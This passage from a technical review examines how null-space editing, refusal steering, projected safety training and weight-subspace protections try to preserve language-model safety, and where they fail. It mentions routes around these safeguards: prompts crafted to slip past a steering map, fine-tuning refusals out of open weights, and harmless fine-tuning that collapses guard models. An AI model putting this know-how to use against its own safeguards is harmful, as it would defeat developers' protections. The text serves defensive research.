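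Engels and colleagues also found that "very early" moves a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. When they moved activations steadily around the ring at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the later response changed in steps, slowly near each day and rapidly in between. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by about a minute, while a shift of the same size outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. The ring therefore behaves more like seven separate states, and ablating the whole plane would leave most of the information about time of day in place.

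### Magnitude and curvature

A feature can also depend on a coordinate's size, regardless of its sign. Suppose the coordinate along v is equally likely to be −3, −1, 1 or 3. Its sign encodes a text's tense (past or present), and its size encodes whether the text is formal (3) or informal (1). The coordinate averages zero for both formal and informal texts, so formality is linearly guarded, although two ReLU units could recover it, as in the earlier four-point example. Ablating v to remove tense would also remove formality, and a linear probe would not detect the loss.

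The weekday ring has a similar property. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, activations moved towards the centre but stayed near the line from the centre to one of the days. At an even split, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain about the day. Ablating the axis through Monday would reduce Monday's distance from the centre to zero and leave Wednesday's almost unchanged. The experiment did not test whether later layers use this distance. If they do, the effect of the ablation would resemble uncertainty about Monday.

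Other features lie on curves. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and Tegmark that found numbers arranged in a helix. As a simplified version, let a model represent the number n as

    (n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

Projecting out the first coordinate leaves only the last digit, so 7, 17 and 27 become identical. Projecting out either of the other coordinates leaves n intact, so no information about the number is lost. In general, a rank-one projection merges two points on a curve only if the difference between them is parallel to the removed direction. The projection also usually moves activations off the curve, to places where later layers may behave unpredictably.

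### Several directions instead of one

Features that are not single directions may be uncommon. Engels and colleagues sorted GPT-2's features into 1,000 clusters and highlighted three clear circles, for days, months and years. They could not tell whether their method had missed others or few exist. They also accept that a circle is linear in a broader sense, since it lies in a plane. Projecting out the plane removes the whole circle, just as projecting out three dimensions removes the helix. Prieto and colleagues add that rings can arise from one-directional features that tend to occur together, which is consistent with the seven separate states that Gupta and colleagues found.

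This is a good argument for removing subspaces instead of single directions, as the refusal cones also suggest. Unrelated features lose little, since removing three of 4,096 dimensions takes away, on average, 0.07% of a random vector's squared length. Removing subspaces does not help with magnitude coding, where linear methods fail to detect the feature.

The developer also has to find the whole subspace. Someone who compares only Monday and Tuesday prompts will find only one direction, the difference between their averages. Ablating that direction makes Monday and Tuesday identical, so a test on those two days will show perfect erasure. On the evenly spaced circle, the ablation also merges Wednesday with Sunday and Thursday with Saturday, but the three pairs and Friday remain distinct from one another.

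## Null-space constraints on editing, safety training and steering

Ablating a direction affects every input whose activation has a component along it. Null-space methods instead project the update. The developer picks inputs on which the model should not change, and allows only updates that leave the edited layer's output for those inputs unchanged. If this constraint holds exactly, the model's final outputs for those inputs also stay the same, however nonlinear the later layers are. In practice it holds only approximately, and only for inputs similar to the ones picked.

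### Why the protected outputs stay the same

Let W be a weight matrix, and let the columns of K₀ be the input vectors, or *keys*, whose outputs should stay the same. If P is a projection with PK₀ = 0, then for any matrix Δ,

    (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀

The outputs for the protected keys stay the same however large Δ is. Suppose the protected keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so P keeps only the third coordinate. A developer wants the output for the key (1, 0, 1) to change by a vector r. Adding r times the third coordinate to the output does this without changing the output for either protected key. The output for (5, −2, 0) also stays the same, since the equation holds for every linear combination of the protected keys.

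This extends to the whole network. If the key at every token position in a prompt is a linear combination of protected keys, the edited matrix gives the same outputs as before, so every later layer receives the same activations, whatever the layers in between compute. If the developer has edited several matrices, each one receives its original keys, so the same argument applies to each in turn.

The constraint also limits what the developer can change. The key (1, 1, 0) is a combination of protected keys, so no permitted update can alter its output. If the protected keys span the whole space, the only permitted update is zero.

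### How AlphaEdit builds the projection

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, use this constraint for *model editing*, which changes individual facts in a model without retraining it. Like earlier editing methods, AlphaEdit treats the second matrix of an MLP as a memory. The key encodes a subject and a relation, such as "the latest Olympic Games were held in", and the matrix's output encodes the answer. An earlier method, MEMIT, minimises the error on new facts plus the error on old ones. AlphaEdit drops the second term and relies on the projection. The steps are:

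1. Estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia, since nobody can list everything a model knows.
2. Compute K₀K₀ᵀ, which is much smaller than K₀ but has the same null space. If xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, then ‖K₀ᵀx‖² = 0, so x is orthogonal to every key.
3. Find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, discard those with eigenvalues above 0.01, and make the rest the columns of a matrix Û.
4. Set P = ÛÛᵀ.
5. Find the update that best fits the new facts, with a penalty on the update's size and another on changes to facts edited earlier.

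The last step has an exact solution:

    ΔP = R K₁ᵀ P (Kₚ Kₚᵀ P + K₁ K₁ᵀ P + I)⁻¹

Here K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, Kₚ the keys of earlier edits, and R the desired changes in output. For a single first edit with key k, let q = Pk be the part of the key that survives the projection. The formula then simplifies to

    ΔP = r qᵀ / (1 + ‖q‖²)

so the output for k moves by a share ‖q‖² / (1 + ‖q‖²) of the desired change r. If q has length 3, the edit gets 90% of the way, and if it has length 1, only 50%. The 1 in the denominator comes from the penalty on size, usually called *regularisation*. It limits every update whether or not there is a projection.

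Fang and colleagues used their null-space method to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. The edits came from CounterFact, a benchmark that replaces true facts with false ones. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases (*efficacy*), compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. On questions about neighbouring facts, whose answers should not change, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 67.9% of the time (*specificity*), compared with 51.6% for MEMIT. The advantage in efficacy depends on the model, since MEMIT already reached 98.6% on GPT-J.

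These are good results, but specificity was 89.5% before editing. AlphaEdit lowered it by more than 20 points on facts it was supposed to leave alone, despite a theorem that preserved knowledge does not change.

### Leakage through the approximate null space

The cut-off in step 3 is part of the explanation. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has full rank. When it does, its null space contains only the zero vector, so an exact constraint would forbid every edit. AlphaEdit can make edits only because it treats small eigenvalues as zero.

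Liu and colleagues define *knowledge leakage* as ‖ΔK₀‖, the square root of the sum of all squared changes in the protected outputs, where Δ is now the update actually applied. Consider an update auᵀ, where a is a unit vector and u is a unit eigenvector of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalue 0.01, right at the cut-off. Its leakage is

    ‖a uᵀ K₀‖ = √(uᵀ K₀ K₀ᵀ u) = √0.01 = 0.1

A leak of 0.1 may be harmless, but 2,000 identical edits leak 200 in total. If each edit has a random sign, the effects partly cancel, and the typical total is 0.1 × √2,000, or about 4.5. These figures assume that K₀K₀ᵀ is a sum over the 100,000 keys. If it is an average, 0.1 is the typical change per key, and one edit leaks about 32 over the whole sample.

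Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's leakage in Llama 3 8B grew over 2,000 edits and was often larger than MEMIT's, although MEMIT uses no projection. This is probably because AlphaEdit dropped the penalty on errors in old facts. It treats all directions within the approximate null space alike, even though some leak much more than others.

For example, suppose a key has a component of 1 along each of two permitted directions, with eigenvalues 0.01 and 0.0001. The smallest update that makes the full edit uses both directions equally and leaks about 0.05. The update that leaks least puts 99% of the edit in the second direction and leaks about 0.01.

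Liu and colleagues also explain why it helps to penalise changes to earlier edits, as AlphaEdit's Kₚ term does. They assume that no two updates point in opposing directions, so leakage can only grow. They prove that the penalty makes the total change to the weights smaller, because it makes each new update closer to orthogonal to the earlier ones. In the arithmetic above, this moves the total from 200 towards 4.5. Protecting randomly chosen keys also reduced the total change, but made the edits noticeably worse.

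BetaEdit restores the penalty for disturbing old facts, adds earlier edits to the protected set, and recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits. The BetaEdit paper reports that the method still worked after 10,000 edits, when most other methods had almost no successful edits left. This repair is sensible, but it replaces the claim of zero change with the trade-off between two errors that AlphaEdit set out to avoid.

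### Projection or regularisation

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) question in *FisherEdit* whether the projection is responsible for AlphaEdit's success. In Llama 3 8B, only a few dozen eigenvalues exceeded the cut-off, so P removed only that many of the 14,336 directions and was almost equal to the identity matrix.

This resemblance is weak evidence by itself. Removing any 50 directions leaves the average diagonal entry of P at about 0.997, but AlphaEdit removes the directions in which the sampled keys are largest, and that choice could matter a great deal.

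The ablation, in which Yang and colleagues disabled the projection but kept the regularisation, is more convincing. Over most of the range of regularisation strengths, results with and without the projection nearly coincided, both for the edits and for neighbouring facts. Changing the strength had a much larger effect. At 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, even with the projection. At 0.001 and above, they stayed bounded, and between 0.001 and 1 the average score varied by only 0.4 to 1.6 points, depending on the model.

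The projection may still improve specificity. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced their own penalty with plain regularisation at a strength of 0.001, which appears to be AlphaEdit without its projection. Specificity on Llama 3 8B was 72.2%, compared with 75.0% for AlphaEdit at the same strength. Repeated runs of AlphaEdit typically varied by about 0.3 points, so the 2.8-point difference is unlikely to be noise, but it is small given that the entire guarantee depends on the projection.

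A stricter projection did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues lowered the cut-off so that P removed more directions, specificity rose but the edits failed more often. This follows from the formula for a single edit, in which removing more directions shortens q, and a shorter q produces less of the desired change.

FisherEdit drops the projection and penalises changes to each weight according to how strongly that weight affects the model's predictions. It scored slightly better than AlphaEdit on average, by 1.1 points on Llama 3 8B. It relies on an approximation that assumes small updates and ignores interactions between weights, so it gives no exact guarantee. But it approximates the change in the model's output probabilities, which is closer to what a developer cares about than the output of one matrix.

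### What happens after 2,000 edits

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran the original experiments with the published code. They got nearly the same efficacy and specificity at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. The table gives efficacy on CounterFact.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
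| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Efficacy compares two answers, so a model choosing at random would score 50%. At 5,000 edits, all four models scored close to 50%, and their specificity was between 46% and 52%. This looks like a general breakdown rather than the loss of a few facts.

However, GPT-J's recovery to 97.8% is strange, since more edits should add leakage. Suresh and Hariharan do not know whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. They also report that no model dropped abruptly to near zero on six general language tasks, which is hard to reconcile with chance-level scores at 5,000 edits. The evidence that AlphaEdit deteriorates somewhere beyond 3,000 edits is fairly good, but these figures do not reliably show where.

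The decline extended beyond facts. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe, held until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply.

After 2,000 edits, the models already wrote incoherently, even though their efficacy and specificity matched those in the original paper. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely fault in the code that generates text, but working around it seemed to help only the unedited models. They could not establish whether the remaining incoherence comes from the code or from the edits. Efficacy can't be used to tell which, because a model can prefer the right one of two answers and still be unable to write a sentence.

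AlphaEdit also worked well on Qwen2.5 3B, with an efficacy of 99.8%, but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. For Gemma 2, Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the extra normalisation after each MLP invalidates the assumptions behind the projection. The normalisation could stop the edit from working, because the method chooses the new output as if the model added it to the residual stream without normalising it. But it can't invalidate the equation for protected keys, because if the edit leaves the MLP's output for a key unchanged, the normalised output is unchanged too.

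### Keys outside the sample

Even an exact null space would protect only the sampled keys and their linear combinations. Suppose the edit from the first example adds r times the third coordinate, and a new prompt produces the key (0.5, 0.5, 0.8). The output for that key changes by 0.8r, which is most of the edit, even if the prompt has nothing to do with the edited fact.

A key depends on the preceding words as well as the fact, so the same fact can have a different key from the one in the sample when it appears in another language, in a long conversation or inside code. If K₀ contains only one key per fact, the other tokens in the same sentence are also unprotected. The argument for the whole network then fails at the first such token, because attention can carry the change to other positions.

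This may account for much of the 20-point drop in specificity. CounterFact's neighbouring questions are about subjects related to the edited one, so their keys probably resemble the edited key. A random sample of Wikipedia facts is unlikely to cover all of those keys. The published results do not separate this effect from leakage.

A larger sample protects more inputs, but each new key that is not a linear combination of the others removes one dimension in which the developer can still edit. No sample can both protect every possible input and leave room for an edit.

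### Merging protected updates

A developer can also lose the guarantee after computing a valid update. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) studies organisations, such as hospitals, that edit a shared model without revealing their edits to each other. Each organisation computes its own AlphaEdit update, and a server combines the updates. An existing method for doing this right-multiplies each update by a weight matrix, with the weight matrices summing to the identity.

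Suppose the protected key is (1, 0), and two organisations submit the one-row updates (0, 1) and (0, 2). Both send the protected key to zero. Let the weight matrices be

    M₁ = |  0.5   0.1 |      M₂ = |  0.5  −0.1 |
         |  0.1   0.5 |           | −0.1   0.5 |

The first update becomes (0.1, 0.5) and the second becomes (−0.2, 1), so the merged update is (−0.1, 1.5). It changes the output for the protected key by −0.1. An ordinary average of the two updates is (0, 1.5), which leaves that output unchanged.

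Sugawara and Okada prove that merging breaks the constraint unless every weight matrix commutes with P or the errors happen to cancel. In GPT-2 XL, with ten organisations making 500 edits each, about 14% of the merged update (by norm) lay outside the permitted space. Specificity was 60.2% and efficacy was 79.7%, compared with 64.4% and 97.1% when one party made all the edits. They fix this by deriving the weights from the projected keys, which keeps the merged update inside the permitted space. This also reproduces the centralised result exactly if each party computes a single update from the same model state.

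### Steering that should vanish on benign prompts

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, carry the idea over to steering. Adding a refusal vector r to every activation makes a model refuse harmful requests, but it also makes the model refuse harmless ones. AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with a linear function of the activation h:

    h′ = h + λ ΔP h

P removes the directions in which benign activations are large, so ΔPh should be close to zero for a benign prompt. A regression then fits Δ so that ΔPh is close to r for harmful prompts. The number λ sets the strength.

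Suppose benign activations have the form (x, y, 0) and harmful ones the form (x, y, 1). Ignoring regularisation, the fitted map multiplies the refusal vector r by the third coordinate. The map acts as both a detector and a steering vector, but it has no threshold, so an unusual but harmless prompt whose activation has a third coordinate of 0.3 gets 30% of r. A harmful prompt whose third coordinate is 0 gets none, and an attacker who knows the map could search for such prompts.

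As with AlphaEdit, the theorem is that steering does not change the sampled benign activations if P sends them exactly to zero. The null space is again approximate, but the projection is far stronger than AlphaEdit's. Sheng and colleagues keep the 60% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues, however large those eigenvalues are. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, this removes about 1,640 directions rather than a few dozen. They computed P from only the last-token activations of about 14,000 benign prompts, so the theorem does not cover the tokens the model generates afterwards.

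In the table, defence is the share of jailbreak prompts that the model refused, averaged over seven kinds of attack. Utility is the average score on four benchmarks: two for mathematics, one for instruction following, and the harmless questions from XSTest.

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Fixed refusal vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Defence | 48.0% | 100.0% | 91.9% |
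| Llama 3.1 8B | Utility | 67.1% | 29.1% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Defence | 20.6% | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Utility | 77.6% | 19.7% | 75.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Defence | 24.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Utility | 63.8% | 2.4% | 62.4% |

AlphaSteer keeps most of the fixed vector's protection with almost no loss of utility. Its training data included none of the seven attack types, so the map also works on some harmful prompts unlike those used to fit it. Conventional refusal training of Llama 3.1 8B on the same amount of data gave a defence rate of only 68.6% and a utility of 56.9%.

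The comparison with the fixed vector does not isolate the effect of the projection, because the fixed vector also lacks the learned dependence on the activation. A control using the same regression without P would isolate it. That control would probably steer many benign prompts too, since the regression uses only harmful prompts, and harmful and benign activations have much in common.

The utility tests also resemble the benign sample, which included 10,000 general instructions and 900 problems from the training split of one of the mathematics benchmarks. A rival method that steers only when a prompt resembles known harmful ones scored zero on both mathematics tests, apparently because it misclassified the problems as harmful requests. AlphaSteer's protected set included mathematics, so its result on XSTest, which was not in the sample, is more informative. Llama 3.1 8B answered 91.2% of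 the harmless questions in that test, down from 92.4%.

### Projecting the gradients of safety training

Safety training often makes a model worse at other tasks, an effect known as the *alignment tax*. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, try to avoid it by projecting the training gradients. They start from GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A separate safety classifier scores the answers. Before each training step, the method multiplies the gradient G of a weight matrix by the projection P, which is computed from 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks with an eigenvalue cut-off of 0.0005.

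Niu and colleagues prove that a step along GP leaves the outputs for the sampled keys unchanged, which is the familiar equation. They also prove that the projection does not turn safety training against itself. Because P is symmetric and P² = P,

    ⟨G, GP⟩ = ‖GP‖²

This is never negative, so a small enough step against GP does not increase the training loss. If the safety gradient lies entirely in the protected directions, GP is zero and training makes no progress.

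The first proof assumes plain gradient steps. Adam, the most common optimiser, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which can break the constraint. For example, the gradient row (1, −2) maps the key (2, 1) to zero, but Adam's first step is roughly proportional to the signs of the entries, (1, −1), which maps the same key to 1. A developer who uses Adam has to project Adam's final update, not just the gradient.

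These are results before and after training. The first three tests measure the share of harmful prompts that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Test | Llama 3 8B before | After | Qwen2.5 7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.5% | 0.2% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2% | 16.8% | 41.9% | 19.5% |
| ALERT | 3.8% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 0.8% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 63.8% | 63.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
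| GSM8K (mathematics) | 75.4% | 76.4% | 81.7% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 96.2% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 94.3% |

Unlike the main AlphaSteer comparison, this work includes a direct control, which is training without the projection. This made the models about as safe but considerably worse at general tasks. Standard GRPO, which penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from the original model's, protected general ability but lost much of the safety. The projection therefore appears to make a difference here. However, none of the seven general benchmarks tests whether the model has started to refuse harmless requests.

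The theorem explains only part of this success. The models also kept their MMLU scores, although the projection was not computed from MMLU data. The constraint did not keep activations for general prompts fixed during training; they moved about as much as under standard GRPO. Niu and colleagues found the same trade-off as in editing. A lower cut-off or a larger sample protected general ability better but made the models less safe, as one would expect if safety and utility share directions in the weights.

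### Protecting refusals

A developer can also use the constraint to protect safe behaviour from later changes. AlphaEdit's protected keys come from Wikipedia facts, which poorly represent the prompts a model should refuse. This may be one reason refusals deteriorated after thousands of edits. Adding keys from harmful prompts and the refusals that follow them would extend the constraint to those examples.

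The protection would have the same gaps as before. A jailbreak that puts a harmful request inside a story or a cipher can produce keys outside the sample, and small leaks can accumulate over many training steps. The constraint is also voluntary, so someone who downloads the weights and wants to remove the refusals can fine-tune the model without the projection.

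## Low-rank safety subspaces in model weights

Low-rank protection identifies safety-related directions from the weights themselves rather than from chosen inputs. The hypothesis is that a few singular directions account for most of the change that safety training makes to a base model's weights, so restricting later fine-tuning along them should preserve safe behaviour.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) show why developers want this protection. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B until the models gave no harmful answers on a benchmark of harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on 100 harmless instruction-following examples. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer (the attack success rate) rose from 0% to between 60% and 86%. Choosing the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety usually lowered this rate, but it still exceeded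 52%.

### Building the subspace

For one weight matrix, let V be the aligned weights minus the base weights, and let U be the matrix whose columns are the k left singular vectors of V with the largest singular values. The projection P = UUᵀ splits any later update Δ into a part inside the subspace spanned by those columns, PΔ, and a part orthogonal to it, (I − P)Δ.

Suppose V is the matrix from the first section with rows (1.8, 2.4) and (−0.8, 0.6). Its singular values are 3 and 1, so the first output axis accounts for 9/10 of its *energy* (the sum of its squared entries). With k = 1, the part of any update inside the subspace is the update's first row. An update with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1) has 5/15 of its energy inside the subspace and 10/15 outside.

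Methods differ in which part of an update they keep. Protecting the subspace means removing PΔ, so that the update adds nothing to the matrix's output along the columns of U. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), SafeLoRA instead projects an update onto the alignment subspace if the update and its projection are too dissimilar. The update comes from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update. *CSULoRA* (2026) also keeps the part inside the subspace, but it shrinks the rest rather than removing it.

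The argument for keeping PΔ is that changes along the alignment directions resemble those that made the model safe. *AsFT* (2025) supports this with the finding that a model stays safe over much larger movements along the alignment direction than along a harmful one. It also finds that harmful updates are mostly orthogonal to the alignment change, but this is less informative because two unrelated updates are nearly orthogonal in a space with billions of dimensions.

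### Are the directions specific to safety?

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis on five Llama and Qwen models. They fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems (useful data), 4,000 harmful answers, or a mixture with 20% harmful data. They then either projected the resulting weight update onto the top singular directions of the alignment change or removed those directions from the update, and added the result to the aligned weights. As controls, they used randomly chosen singular vectors of the alignment change and the singular vectors of a random matrix.

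The share of energy that the projection kept, ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖², grew in proportion to the number of directions. It was about the same for the alignment directions as for both controls, and for useful updates as for harmful ones, so neither kind of fine-tuning concentrates in the alignment directions.

The effects on behaviour did differ. The table shows the results when they kept half of the directions. Accuracy is measured on school mathematics problems after useful fine-tuning. Harm is the average score, from 1 to 5, that another model gave to answers after harmful fine-tuning. The random column uses the random matrix; the other control gave similar numbers.

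| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Random half | Top half | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Accuracy | 13% | 22% | 25% | 36% |
| | Harm | 2.80 | 3.34 | 3.51 | 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | Accuracy | 20% | 25% | 26% | 30% |
| | Harm | 1.74 | 2.15 | 2.61 | 3.41 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 47% | 53% | 55% | 61% |
| | Harm | 1.55 | 1.74 | 1.92 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy | 61% | 64% | 65% | 72% |
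| | Harm | 1.47 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy | 74% | 75% | 76% | 81% |
| | Harm | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.66 | 2.12 |

The top directions amplified both useful and harmful updates. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along these directions changes behaviour strongly, regardless of the training data.

In Llama 2 7B, the top half of the directions produced 52% of the increase in harm, compared with 25% for the random half. The corresponding figures for mathematics accuracy were about 60% and 50%. The advantage over random directions was also larger for harm in all three Qwen models. But the accuracies differ by only one to three points, which is close to sampling error, so this is at most a hint that the directions matter more for safety than for mathematics. Keeping the top 1% of directions in Llama 2 7B raised the harm score only from 1.74 to 1.81.

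The contaminated data tested protection more directly. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on it raised accuracy from 20% to 30% and harm from 1.74 to 3.08. If the harmful part of the update lay in the alignment subspace, removing that subspace should have reduced harm faster than accuracy. Instead, removing it was worse than removing random directions, because accuracy fell faster while harm fell at a similar rate.

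Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a safety subspace elsewhere in the weights, by comparing the main directions of different updates. For each update, they kept enough left singular vectors to account for a chosen share of its energy. If A and B hold the vectors for two updates, with a and b columns, the overlap is

    ‖AᵀB‖² / min(a, b)

The overlap is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. Random subspaces of 40 and 100 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 100/4,096, or about 0.02.

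All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. The alignment and harmful updates never had the largest overlap in any layer of any model. They change safety in opposite ways, so if safety had its own subspace, they should share it. In the main comparison, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. This could be partly because both started from the aligned model, while the alignment update did not. That would not explain another set of runs, in which safety training of the base model overlapped most with useful fine-tuning.

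Those runs were meant to isolate safety from the general instruction-following that alignment also teaches, but they are a weak test. After the safety training, Llama 2 7B had a harm score of 3.54, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for the standard aligned model. A model that has learned little safety may not have a clear safety subspace.

The main results were the same for a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and for projections applied to single layers. In the two models tested, general knowledge and the rate of refusing harmless prompts barely changed, so the lower harm scores did not come from lost knowledge or from refusing too much.

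The same overlap measure is less convincing when applied to activations. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics prompts. But the measure uses the directions with the most energy, and a direction can separate two classes perfectly while accounting for very little energy. If activations have length 100 and harmful prompts differ from harmless ones by 1 along one direction, that difference is 0.01% of the squared length. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along a refusal direction works in a given model, but argue that this does not establish a stable subspace specific to safety.

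### Studies that report a usable separation

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained LoRA adapters on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers and no general data. In Qwen2.5 7B, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks fell from 40.1% to 7.8%, while the score on a mathematics test fell only from 71.2% to 70.2%. Full fine-tuning on the same data reduced the jailbreak success rate to 0.05% but lowered the mathematics score to 60.4%.

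They explain this by orthogonality. For each weight matrix, they measured the largest inner product between the eight main input directions of the original weights and those of the safety update. It was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

The LoRA figure, below 0.1, is not far from what an unrelated update would give. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest of the 64 inner products would be about 0.04, and the largest across 200 matrices about 0.06. Eight directions are also a small part of what a weight matrix does. The activations are better evidence. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, yet it moved the activations of harmless prompts less and those of jailbreaks more.

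LoRA does not always preserve ability this well. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supervised safety training with LoRA reduced Llama 3.1 8B's instruction-following score from 67.3% to 51.2%, while full fine-tuning reduced it only to 57.1%.

Sun and colleagues propose *orthogonal gradient projection*, which protects general ability during safety training. They compute the gradient g of the loss on a small sample of general data. For a small weight change δ,

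    L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ⟨g, δ⟩

so a change orthogonal to g leaves the loss on that sample the same to first order. The method computes one such gradient for helpfulness and another for truthfulness, and subtracts the components along both from each safety gradient. The projection of Niu and colleagues fixes a layer's output for sampled inputs, whereas this one fixes only two average losses, and only approximately.

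Although the projection removed little, it improved instruction following. After supervised training followed by DPO, Qwen2.5 7B scored 64.0% with the projection and 51.9% without it. With the projection, the model also did slightly better on one safety test, slightly worse on another, and 1.5 points worse on general knowledge, which neither gradient directly represents.

In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) protect safety during later fine-tuning by freezing some of the weights after a change of coordinates. They compute the singular directions U of a layer's input activations on harmful prompts and refusals, and transform the weight matrix W into W̃ = WU. They then freeze the 10% of entries in W̃ to which the safety loss is most sensitive and train the rest.

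In a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B, the average attack success rate after ordinary fine-tuning was 53.8%. Freezing 10% of the original weights reduced it to 34.0%, and freezing half of them reduced it to 18.4%. Freezing 10% in the new coordinates reduced it to 14.7%. The change of coordinates mattered less in the standard chat model, where the attack success rate was 20.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 9.2% with the most important original weights frozen, and 6.9% with freezing in the new coordinates. Mathematics accuracy was 1.4 points lower with freezing in the new coordinates than with freezing the original weights.

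Freezing 1% in the new coordinates worked as well as freezing 10%. This could mean that safety is highly concentrated there, or that freezing is not the main cause, since optimisers such as Adam take different steps when the coordinates change. A run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would distinguish these explanations.

### What the studies disagree about

These results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Mou and colleagues measured how much a safety update overlaps with the main directions of the original weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues measured whether other updates use the same directions as the safety update. A safety adapter can be orthogonal to the original weights' main directions and still share directions with the next fine-tuning update.

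Sun and Kim and their colleagues measured behaviour after training under a constraint, which is closer to what a developer needs but does not require a subspace specific to safety. The timing also matters because projecting finished updates, as Ponkshe and colleagues did, deletes part of what the model has learned. A model constrained during training can instead learn the task through the remaining directions.

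Even so, constraints based on the alignment change can limit what a model learns from fine-tuning. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, *AsFT* kept the attack success rate of Llama 2 7B at 5.3%, but mathematics accuracy after fine-tuning was 19.7%, compared with 41.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues measured about 20% for the same model before fine-tuning, so the constraint seems to have prevented almost all of the improvement in mathematics.

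### Guard models after harmless fine-tuning

Guard models are classifiers that screen the prompts sent to another model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless instruction examples. Before fine-tuning, they computed a 32-dimensional safety subspace from each model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and they kept it fixed. They measured *drift*, the average distance that activations moved within this subspace, and *separation*, the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations.

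| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Drift | Separation before | Separation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 48.6 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| LlamaGuard | 5% | 15% | 46.0 | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 17.2 | 11.0 | 7.9 |

Hossain and colleagues attribute Granite Guardian's collapse to safety representations concentrated in a few fragile directions. But its activations also had a cosine similarity of exactly zero to the original activations, and none of its outputs were recognisable as refusals or as harmful answers. This looks more like a numerical failure than a classifier that has lost the ability to detect harm, especially after such a short training run.

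The refusal rates are also unreliable. They come from a keyword search of the answers to 20 prompts, but guard models normally produce labels rather than refusals. The search could not classify 90% of LlamaGuard's answers even before fine-tuning.

A larger test of WildGuard is more credible. Fine-tuning raised the model's attack success rate across four benchmarks from 9.2% to 17.1%, although it had drifted far less than the other two models. Hossain and colleagues then added a training penalty for movement within the subspace. This lowered the rate to 3.6%, below the original, but drift barely changed (17.21 without the penalty and 17.17 with it). Drift within a fixed subspace was therefore a poor guide to safety, both when fine-tuning damaged safety and when the penalty restored it.

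### Why small overlaps can matter

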